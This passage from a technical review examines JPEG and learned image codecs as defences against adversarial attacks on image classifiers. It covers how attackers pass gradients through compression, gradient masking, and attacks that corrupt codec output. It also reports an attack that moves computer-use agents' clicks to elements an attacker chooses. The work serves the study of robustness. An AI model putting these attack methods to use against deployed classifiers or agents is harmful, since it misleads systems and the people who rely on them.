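Coarser rounding removes more of the perturbation, but it also damages the picture. Das and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by retraining the classifier. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and trained it further on copies compressed at a single quality, repeating this for eight qualities from 20 to 90. Each retrained network did best on test images compressed at its own quality. Against large FGSM perturbations, retraining raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points over compression alone. Some of that gain may not be real robustness, because the attacker had the original network's weights but not the retrained network's.

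Their full defence, SHIELD, also makes the compression unpredictable. It compresses each 8×8 block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, so the attacker can't know which rounding steps will apply to a block. Four networks, each retrained at one of those qualities, then vote on the label. With FGSM at 4 grey levels, a scheme with 64 votes reached 60.13% accuracy, only slightly more than the 59.29% SHIELD reached with four.

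The accuracies below were measured against attackers who did not know about the defence. DeepFool, like C&W, searches for a very small perturbation that succeeds. Iterated FGSM repeats the FGSM step. Both FGSM attacks had a budget of 4.

| Defence | No attack | C&W | DeepFool | Iterated FGSM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.59% | 10.29% | 9.78% | 7.49% | 18.40% |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 74.95% | 74.37% | 74.41% | 52.52% | 44.00% |
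| JPEG, quality 60 | 72.97% | 72.46% | 72.52% | 60.74% | 49.33% |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 67.72% | 67.32% | 67.34% | 62.43% | 55.81% |
| SHIELD | 72.11% | 71.85% | 71.88% | 65.63% | 59.29% |

C&W and DeepFool stop just past the decision boundary, so even the lightest compression removes nearly all of their effect. Without a defence, iterated FGSM is more effective than FGSM, but after compression it is less effective. PGD showed a similar pattern in the uploads to Facebook.

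Accuracy against iterated FGSM rose by 45 points at quality 100, which is odd because rounding at that quality moves a coefficient by at most half a unit and cannot erase typical changes of up to 4. JPEG software often averages the colour planes at every quality, which may explain some of the gain. A mistake in the evaluation may explain more. Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, report that the original code cropped each image to its centre before classifying it, and that the attacks had not allowed for this. They found that the crop contributed significantly to SHIELD's reported robustness. If the plain JPEG tests used the same code, the crop inflated those results too.

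Other designs changed the compressor instead of the classifier. JPEG's example quantization tables are designed for human vision, but a network may depend on different frequencies. The feature distillation method of Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore tunes the quantization steps for networks, aiming to round away perturbations but keep the detail a classifier needs. Researchers also tried JPEG2000, a later format that replaces JPEG's separate 8×8 cosine blocks with wavelets and so leaves no block edges.

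### How attackers get a gradient through JPEG

All these defences include a rounding step before the network, so the gradient an attacker computes through them is zero. Das and colleagues counted this as a strength of JPEG, although attackers already had two ways around it.

One is to replace rounding with a curve that has a useful slope. If t is a coefficient divided by its quantization step, a common choice is

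r(t) = round(t) + (t − round(t))³

with slope 3 (t − round(t))². For a step of 16, a coefficient of 2 gives t = 0.125 and a slope of 0.05, while a coefficient of 7 gives t = 0.4375 and a slope of 0.57. The gradient therefore directs the attack to coefficients near a rounding threshold, which are the ones that a small change can flip.

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, put a differentiable approximation of JPEG in front of the target network and attacked the two together. They combined several compression levels so that the adversarial images would survive a range of quality settings. Against a model defended by JPEG, their images succeeded up to 691 times as often as those of a baseline attack. That ratio mainly reflects how rarely the baseline worked. No attack can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the baseline must have succeeded on fewer than 0.15% of images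 in that case.

The other way keeps the real compressor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Applied to JPEG, each iteration works as follows:

1. Compress the current image with real JPEG, decode it and run the classifier.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the decoded pixels.
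3. Carry that gradient back to the original pixels through a smooth substitute for JPEG.
4. Move the original pixels a small step, and clip them to the budget.

The simplest substitute is to treat compression as if it changed nothing and pass the gradient back unchanged. This is reasonable because a compressed photograph looks much like the original. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in the forward pass as well made attacks many times weaker or useless. The attacker is then optimizing against a system that differs from the real one.

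With the simplest substitute, the attacker uses the same gradient as Evans and colleagues but has to add the perturbation to the original image before encoding.

Tuning JPEG's quantization table to neural networks does not protect against either attack, because the attacker can use any table with the smooth approximation of JPEG's rounding or with the real compressor.

### SHIELD against an attacker who knows it

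Cornelius and colleagues, who include several of SHIELD's designers, attacked it with a differentiable JPEG. They dealt with the random qualities by averaging. For each image, they computed the scores f of every network M in the ensemble at each of the four qualities q, and attacked the mean:

(1/16) Σ_M Σ_q f(JPEG(x, q), M)

Cornelius and colleagues removed the accidental crop and varied what the attacker knew. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 16 grey levels, run on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It targeted the class to which the attacked model gave the lowest probability.

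| Attacker's knowledge | SHIELD's accuracy | Images given the attacker's chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% | – |
| Architecture only | 38.1% | 0% |
| Architecture and JPEG settings, but no weights | 21.4% | 0% |
| Everything | 1.7% | 64.3% |

In the third row, the attacker trained four networks on compressed images and attacked those instead. Accuracy fell well below the second row's 38.1%, although part of the difference may come from attacking four networks rather than one. Access to the weights accounts for the rest of the fall. Knowing the weights of one of the four networks reduced accuracy to 20.3% on average.

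The 1.7% isn't directly comparable to SHIELD's 59.29%, because the budget was four times the one in the original FGSM tests. The fall from 38.1% to 1.7% at the same budget is a fairer measure of how much the defence loses when the attacker knows everything.

SHIELD's four networks all started from the same weights, which might help an attack on one work on the others. Cornelius and colleagues therefore trained a second set from scratch on compressed images. An attacker with full knowledge could force the chosen class on 48.9% of images, compared with 64.3% for the original networks, but still reduced the new ensemble's accuracy from 77% to 2.2%.

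### What JPEG keeps under stronger attacks

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) placed JPEG in front of standard ImageNet classifiers and compared several ways of attacking through it. Besides using a smooth version of JPEG and the simplest substitute, they trained a substitute of their own, a U-Net (a network that turns one image into another), on pairs of images from before and after compression.

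With JPEG and no attack, a ResNet-50 classified 70.30% of the photographs correctly. The table gives its accuracy under PGD at three budgets.

| How the attacker treats JPEG | Steps | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 10 | 65.68% | 60.76% | 49.48% |
| Real JPEG forward, gradient passed back unchanged | 10 | 18.70% | 10.01% | 6.58% |
| Gradient through smooth JPEG | 10 | 8.72% | 5.19% | 2.86% |
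| Real JPEG forward, gradient through trained substitute | 100 | 5.19% | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Gradient through smooth JPEG | 400 | 0.26% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The last row comes from a smaller sample of 5,000 images. Accuracy on that sample was 71.02% without an attack, and an attack with a budget of only 2/255 cut it to 1.44%.

Räber and colleagues treat the trained substitute as the best attack on JPEG, but in their main comparison they gave it ten times as many steps as the others. With 400 steps, the smooth version of JPEG did better at 4/255 and 8/255. The 8.72% that survived ten steps therefore did so mostly because the attack was unfinished. The choice of substitute probably matters less than the number of steps.

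One adaptive attack ignored the classifier and tried only to make JPEG distort the picture as much as possible. It failed, leaving the ResNet-50 with 68.67% accuracy at 4/255, barely less than without an attack. An attacker can exploit the way JPEG enlarges some small changes, but the enlarged errors do little harm unless the attacker chooses them to mislead the classifier. AdvDrop succeeds because it picks the rounding steps that mislead the network.

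In another test by Räber and colleagues, JPEG also lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked images, from 80.64% to 71.54%. An operator facing a determined attacker with full access would lose those nine points and gain almost no protection.

### Compressing the image fifty times

Räber and colleagues had earlier reported that repeated compression strengthens the defence, but their new tests trace the apparent gain to how the attacker computed gradients. With 50 rounds of JPEG and a budget of 8/255, the ResNet-50 kept 67.92% accuracy when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% when the attacker computed them through one round and used the result against all 50. With a single round of JPEG, attacked directly, accuracy was 5.50%.

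The extra rounds of compression were hiding the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. To confirm this, Räber and colleagues generated adversarial images through 25 rounds and tested them on the ResNet-50 without compression. The images had little effect even on this undefended network, which classified 78.94% of them correctly, 1.7 points less than without an attack.

This is unsurprising given the arithmetic of rounding. Further rounds of compression with the same table and block grid change the image very little, but the gradient must pass through every one. With the cubic curve described above, a value 0.4 away from a whole number has a slope of 0.48 in the first round. In the second round the value is 0.064 away and the slope is 0.012. In the third it is 0.0003 away and the slope is 0.0000002. The three slopes multiply to about one billionth. Pixel rounding and clipping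 disturb this pattern in practice, but each round still tends to flatten the slope further.

### Attackers who do not adapt

JPEG remains useful against an attacker who doesn't expect it. In Räber and colleagues' tests, the ResNet-50 kept 93% of its accuracy under an attack at 4/255 that ignored the compression. JPEG helped the vision transformer ViT-B/16 much less. With JPEG, the transformer's accuracy was 74.80% without an attack and 36.86% under the same kind of attack at 4/255. At 8/255 the transformer kept 15.34%, while the ResNet-50 kept 60.76%. Perturbations made for the transformer may contain more low frequencies, which JPEG preserves, but Räber and colleagues did not test this.

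In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models for software agents that operate a computer. Each model takes a screenshot and an instruction and decides where to click. Ran and Zhao used PGD for 100 steps with a budget of 16 grey levels, then saved the attacked screenshots as JPEGs at quality 75.

| Result | OS-Atlas, no JPEG | OS-Atlas, JPEG | UGround, no JPEG | UGround, JPEG |
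|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct clicks without an attack | 84.20% | 79.25% | 88.29% | 87.50% |
| Attack makes the model miss | 75.07% | 19.61% | 72.93% | 16.83% |
| Attack moves the click to a chosen element | 44.86% | 4.55% | 62.67% | 3.75% |

The attack figures count only tasks the model would otherwise get right. JPEG alone makes OS-Atlas fail on at least 5.9% of these, so compression causes some of the remaining misses. A light blur protected the models about as well as JPEG, so the benefit comes from disturbing a finely tuned perturbation and not from anything specific to JPEG. Ran and Zhao point out that their test did not cover attacks optimized through the compression.

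In the order experiment of Evans and colleagues, compression after FGSM restored part of the lost accuracy, though here too the attacker had not planned for JPEG. But Cornelius and colleagues argue that the list of known defences is short enough for an attacker to try them one by one. The attacks trained on simulated Facebook processing show that an attacker doesn't need the exact compressor. JPEG takes little compute and can reasonably serve as a filter against ready-made attacks, but an operator shouldn't assume that attackers haven't planned for it.

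### Retraining and attacks after compression

Retraining on compressed images might also make the network less fragile on them, which would help against an attacker who changes the decoded pixels. But Das et al. and Cornelius et al. perturbed images only before compression, and Evans et al., who attacked after it, leave adversarial training on compressed images to future work. None of the three studies tests whether retraining removes the amplification.

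Retraining of this kind alone is unlikely to stop a strong attack, because the network never sees an adversarial example during training. The networks that Cornelius and colleagues trained from scratch on JPEGs fell to 2.2% accuracy under attack, even though the perturbation had to pass through the compressor. An attacker who could bypass the compressor would probably do at least as well with the same limit on perturbation size.

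Retraining could still remove the extra fragility that compression causes, if that fragility comes from unfamiliar artefacts rather than lost information. An experimenter could test this by attacking each of SHIELD's four networks, retrained at qualities 20, 40, 60 and 80, on decoded images of all four qualities and comparing the smallest successful perturbations. If unfamiliar artefacts are the cause, each network would be hardest to attack near its own training quality, whereas lost information would make all four easier to attack as image quality falls.

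## Learned codecs as a defence and as a target

JPEG applies the same cosine patterns to every picture and rounds the resulting coefficients using a table fixed in advance. A learned codec replaces the cosine patterns with neural networks trained on many images, and its pictures usually look much better than JPEG's at small file sizes. If JPEG's artefacts cause some of a classifier's errors, a learned codec might protect the classifier better than JPEG does. But a learned codec is also a neural network, so an attacker can target the codec as well as the classifier.

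### How a learned codec works

Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, describe a process with four stages. An encoder network E turns the image into an array of numbers called latents, and a rounding step Q coarsens them. The codec then packs the rounded latents losslessly, spending fewer bits on values that are easy to predict. Finally, a decoder network G unpacks them and builds a picture:

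C(x) = G(Q(E(x)))

JPEG has the same stages, but its transform and inverse are fixed and linear. JPEG AI, the first complete image compression standard built on neural networks, uses the learned design.

Training adjusts the networks to minimize a weighted sum:

loss = rate + λ · distortion − β · realism

The rate is the number of bits the compressed image needs. Distortion is the average difference between a picture and its decoded version, measured for example by squared error. Realism is high when decoded images, taken as a population, have similar statistics to natural photographs. Unlike distortion, realism can be judged without the original pictures.

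Suppose the rounded latents record that part of a picture shows leaves but not where each leaf is. A decoder trained for low distortion does best by averaging over the possible positions, which gives a green blur. A decoder trained for realism generates natural-looking leaves that match the original pixels less closely than the blur does.

Hyperprior and ELIC are codecs trained for low distortion. HiFiC adds realism by training the decoder against a second network, which is trained to distinguish decoded pictures from real ones. MRIC and CRDR let the user set β, which controls the trade-off between low distortion and realism, so the same codec can produce a blurry picture or one with invented detail, such as leaves.

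### The claim of April 2025

In April 2025, Räber, Plesner and colleagues proposed learned codecs as a defence in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. They reasoned that a codec designed around human perception would discard an invisible perturbation but keep what people and classifiers need. They tested HiFiC and ELIC against JPEG at quality 25 on Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The learned codecs used about 0.15 bits per pixel and JPEG used 0.78. The table gives accuracy under ten steps of iterated FGSM with a budget of 4/255.

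| Defence | ResNet-50, attacker ignores codec | ResNet-50, attack through codec | ViT-B/16, attacker ignores codec | ViT-B/16, attack through codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | – | 4% | – |
| JPEG | 99% | 28% | 90% | 11% |
| ELIC | 98% | 54% | 98% | 50% |
| HiFiC | 97% | 38% | 99% | 26% |

Both learned codecs beat JPEG when the attacker computed gradients through the compressor, although all three defences lost much of their effect. When the attacker ignored the codec, the learned codecs beat JPEG only on the vision transformer. At 8/255, the transformer kept 56% accuracy with JPEG and 97% or 98% with the learned codecs.

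Repeated compression seemed to help further, but the tests masked the attacker's gradient. At 8/255, five rounds of JPEG raised ResNet-50's accuracy above 90%, and seven rounds of ELIC or HiFiC raised it to about 40%. Räber and colleagues always sent the gradient through every round, and their later tests with JPEG showed that this masks it. They found the same pattern with CRDR, where the best attack on the repeated codec used fewer rounds than the defence did.

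### The August re-examination

In the August 2025 tests that also covered JPEG, Räber and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers behind several learned codecs, using each codec's own gradient and substitutes for it. For CRDR and MRIC, they also computed the gradient at one realism setting and used it to attack the codec at another. The table gives ResNet-50's lowest accuracy in their main comparison at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Most attacks in that comparison took ten steps. The last column divides this lowest accuracy by the accuracy without an attack.

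| Codec | Realism | No attack | Strongest attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | Low | 78.73% | 0.98% | 1% |
| HiFiC | High | 61.53% | 11.83% | 19% |
| ELIC | Low | 60.03% | 16.43% | 27% |
| MRIC | Low | 52.80% | 26.68% | 51% |
| MRIC | High | 63.06% | 39.00% | 62% |
| CRDR | Low | 46.02% | 16.30% | 35% |
| CRDR | High | 61.72% | 34.50% | 56% |

The Hyperprior codec is a clear case of gradient masking. Accuracy was 78.84% under PGD through the codec's own gradient, as high as without an attack. An attack that ignored the codec cut accuracy to 48.76%. Replacing the codec's gradient with random numbers made almost no difference, even over 400 steps, so that gradient held no useful information. Using a substitute gradient from a trained U-Net reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

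CRDR's resistance did not vanish in this way, but much of it depended on how briefly the attack ran. These are the results of PGD through CRDR's own gradient at 4/255, on 5,000 images:

| Steps | High realism | Low realism |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 16.24% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 9.38% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.24% |
| 200 | 19.94% | 7.70% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 7.68% |

By 400 steps, accuracy has nearly stopped falling in both columns, and it is still 2.5 times as high with high realism as with low. At 16/255, the same attack reduces accuracy to 1.30% with high realism and 0.26% with low.

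### Does realism protect the classifier?

Räber and colleagues argue that realism gives genuine protection because it keeps decoded pictures close to the photographs the classifier learned from and adds invented detail that hides what remains of the perturbation. In both CRDR and MRIC, accuracy under attack rose steadily as they increased realism.

To check whether realism merely hides the gradient, they also plotted the loss around attacked images and measured how much it varied, since a jagged loss surface is a common sign of gradient masking. The standard deviation was 0.33 for CRDR with low realism and 0.32 with high realism, so realism did not make the surface rougher. It was 0.05 without a codec, which suggests that CRDR itself causes some masking at either setting.

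Realism also raises accuracy when there is no attack, from 46% to 62% for CRDR. At low realism, 16.6% of the original accuracy survives 400 attack steps. If the same share survived at high realism, accuracy would be 10.3%. The measured figure is 19.22%, so the higher starting accuracy explains less than a quarter of the gap between the two settings.

The rest of the gap could still arise because the classifier's training data included few blurred, low-realism pictures. As with JPEG, retraining the classifier on such pictures would test this. If the gap closed, an operator could get the benefit without using a codec that invents detail.

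Comparisons between different codecs support the realism account less well. HiFiC is more realistic than ELIC, but ELIC kept more accuracy at 4/255 in both the April and August tests. In August, the two had almost the same accuracy without an attack, and HiFiC was slightly ahead at 8/255 and above. Räber and colleagues instead compare HiFiC with Hyperprior, which makes realism look very effective. But Hyperprior lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only about two points, so it probably changes the pictures very little and lets most of the perturbation through. HiFiC and Hyperprior differ in how much they discard as well as in realism.

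A better attack might also lower the 19.22% accuracy. With ten steps at 8/255, accuracy with the high-realism CRDR was 24.32% when the attacker used the gradient at the codec's own realism setting, but 21.18% when the attacker used the gradient at a much lower setting. The published results do not include a 400-step attack that uses the lower setting. The experiments also use only PGD and do not repeat runs with different random seeds.

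Codecs that decode with a diffusion model, which builds a picture by removing noise in many small steps, produce the most realistic images. Räber and colleagues found that testing them would take too much computation, but they attacked a related defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the image without compressing it. Cleaning 100 images took over an hour, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR.

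The attack ran for 100 steps at 8/255 against a shortened version of the defence, starting with 64 correctly classified images. Because the defence is random, an image can be classified correctly at one step and incorrectly at the next. On average, 28.1% were classified correctly in the second half of the attack, but only 14.1% were never misclassified. Multiplying these figures by the defence's 70.7% accuracy without an attack gives overall accuracies of about 20% and 10%. CRDR with high realism kept 8.86% accuracy at the same budget and number of steps, so if we count only images that were never misclassified, the diffusion model was hardly better.

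### Adding a codec to a robust classifier

The defence made things worse for classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues took the 11 best ImageNet networks they could obtain from RobustBench and put CRDR in front of them, with high quality and high realism. Two of the methods behind these networks, MeanSparse and MixedNUTS, also feature in the CIFAR-100 tests of Evans and colleagues. Accuracy fell for every network at every budget:

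| Budget | Range without codec | Range with CRDR | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.9–81.5% | 73.5–80.1% | 1.4–2.7 |
| 4/255 | 58.0–70.7% | 52.2–66.8% | 3.9–6.0 |
| 8/255 | 38.8–51.1% | 32.6–46.0% | 5.1–7.8 |
| 16/255 | 14.3–25.1% | 11.6–17.3% | 2.7–7.8 |

Unlike the tests of adversarially trained networks by Evans and colleagues, this experiment includes accuracy on compressed images without an attack. At 4/255, the share of accuracy that remained under attack fell for every network, by 3.4 to 5.8 points, so errors caused by compression alone do not account for the whole loss.

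This is better evidence that compression can harm robustness, but it concerns a different attacker, one who perturbs the image before compression, where we would normally expect compression to help. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether decoded images lie closer to a decision boundary.

Räber and colleagues suggest two causes. CRDR may discard the features that robust networks rely on, or the networks may be overfitted to clean ImageNet photographs and to the kind of noise that PGD produces. The codec may also enlarge the perturbation. Adversarial training prepares a network for changes up to a certain size, and a change of 4/255 in the encoder's input could be larger in the decoder's output. Measuring the largest pixel difference between C(x+δ) and C(x) would test this.

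An operator who can use an adversarially trained network has little reason to rely on a codec for defence. The 11 adversarially trained networks kept at least 58% accuracy under attack at 4/255 without a codec, compared with 34.50% for the ordinary ResNet-50 with CRDR compressing its inputs.

### Attacks that ruin the picture

An attacker can also aim at the codec and ignore the classifier. A common goal is to make the decoded picture as different as possible from the picture that went in:

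maximize ‖C(x′) − x′‖ while keeping ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Another attack inflates the compressed file, which wastes storage and bandwidth. *MALICE* (2022) studies this kind of attack, and later work reports that it increased file size up to 56-fold.

Kovalev and colleagues compared three versions of JPEG AI with nine other learned codecs under six attacks. JPEG AI was relatively robust, and version 6.1 did better than 5.1, but attacks that changed only brightness still worked. Attacks made for one version also damaged pictures compressed with other versions, so keeping a new version secret offers limited protection. Compressed files grew even when the attack wasn't designed to enlarge them. The researchers computed their attacks on a simplified JPEG AI without its optional tools, then tested them on the full codec, so attacks computed on the full codec might do more damage.

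The codec that did worst, CDC, decodes with a diffusion model. Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *NIC-RobustBench*, found the same in a larger comparison of ten codec families. For each attack they measured

Δ = similarity(x, x′) − similarity(C(x), C(x′))

A positive Δ means that the clean and attacked pictures differ more after the codec than before it. The study measured similarity with VMAF, a quality score that runs to 100, and with other methods. Under the attack on reconstruction, Δ averaged 2.8 points for MBT-2018, an older and smaller codec. For JPEG AI 7.1, it averaged 7.7 or 9.7, depending on the operating mode. The averages were 15.6 for HiFiC and 40.1 for CDC.

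These results may not contradict the case for realism, even though HiFiC and CDC are among the most realistic codecs, because the two groups measure different things. If an attack makes a decoder generate different leaves, the similarity score falls, but the picture still shows a tree and the classifier may still label it correctly. Räber and colleagues saw something similar in CRDR, where attacks changed the generated texture but the pictures still looked realistic.

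The size of HiFiC and CDC may also help explain their weakness. Bychkov and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a codec's number of parameters and the average effect of the attacks on it. To separate the effect of size from that of design, they point to QRes-VAE, a generative codec about as large as ELIC but more vulnerable. That comparison is weak because QRes-VAE's three versions had Δ values of 3.5, 17.4 and 24.7, one below ELIC's average of 11.9 and two above it.

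They also conclude that within a family, the versions that compress most are the most robust. Their VMAF figures for ELIC show the opposite, with a Δ of 17.2 for the version with the smallest files and 3.9 for the one with the largest. Heavier compression therefore does not reliably protect the picture.

The perturbation can be extremely small. Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025), in *T-MLA*, work with wavelet coefficients, which describe an image's detail at several scales. They change a coefficient w using a noise value n:

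w′ = sign(w) · log(exp(|w|) + n)

For small n, this adds about n · exp(−|w|) to the coefficient's magnitude, so strong coefficients, which describe edges, change less than weak ones. The attack optimizes n to reach a chosen level of damage.

| Codec | Attack | PSNR of attacked input | PSNR after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng2020-Anchor | PGD | 40.2 dB | 8.9 dB |
| Cheng2020-Anchor | T-MLA | 55.8 dB | 25.0 dB |
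| Cheng2020-Attention | T-MLA | 49.1 dB | 25.2 dB |
| LIC-TCM | T-MLA | 54.3 dB | 25.7 dB |

For Cheng2020-Anchor, 55.8 dB corresponds to a typical change of 0.4 grey levels, and 25.0 dB to an error of about 14 levels, including the codec's ordinary error. PGD did far more damage but changed the input more. The T-MLA attacker needs full access to the codec and about 20 minutes per picture on a data-centre chip. The published algorithm doesn't round pixels to whole numbers, so saving the attacked picture in an ordinary file might erase part of such a small change.

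### What a ruined picture does to classification

Kalmykov and colleagues report picture quality and file size, not classification. Bychkov and colleagues ran a ResNet-50 on decoded pictures, with and without attacks on the reconstruction. The attacks changed accuracy by less than five percentage points for 34 of 38 codec versions. The largest loss was 18.7 points, for the most vulnerable version of QRes-VAE, and the attacks harmed object detection more than classification.

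Attacks that only degrade the reconstructed image can still cause classification errors if the perturbation budget is large enough. When Räber and colleagues attacked only the reconstruction, ResNet-50's accuracy on images compressed with ELIC fell from 60.03% to 54.48% at a budget of 4/255 and to 36.47% at 16/255. Attacks that targeted the classifier through the same codec reduced accuracy to 16.43% and 0.34% at those budgets.

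Sui, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Learned Image Compression-Resistant Adversarial Perturbations*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that attacking a classifier through the codec is highly effective. Their ResNet-20 was 91.25% accurate without an attack. PGD through a Cheng2020 codec, with a budget of 16 grey levels, cut this to 5.53% at the codec's highest quality level and 18.75% at its lowest. Accuracy under attack was higher with heavy compression, as one would expect when the perturbation has to pass through the codec.

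The attacker also needs to know the quality level. With a budget of 4 grey levels, accuracy at the highest quality level was 32.53% under a perturbation made for that level and 87.19% under one made for the lowest. Attacking two well-chosen quality levels together reduced average accuracy across all six levels to 46.81%, compared with 53.28% for two levels picked at random. Sui and colleagues trained separate codecs to prepare these combined attacks, so the attacker did not need the exact codec in use.
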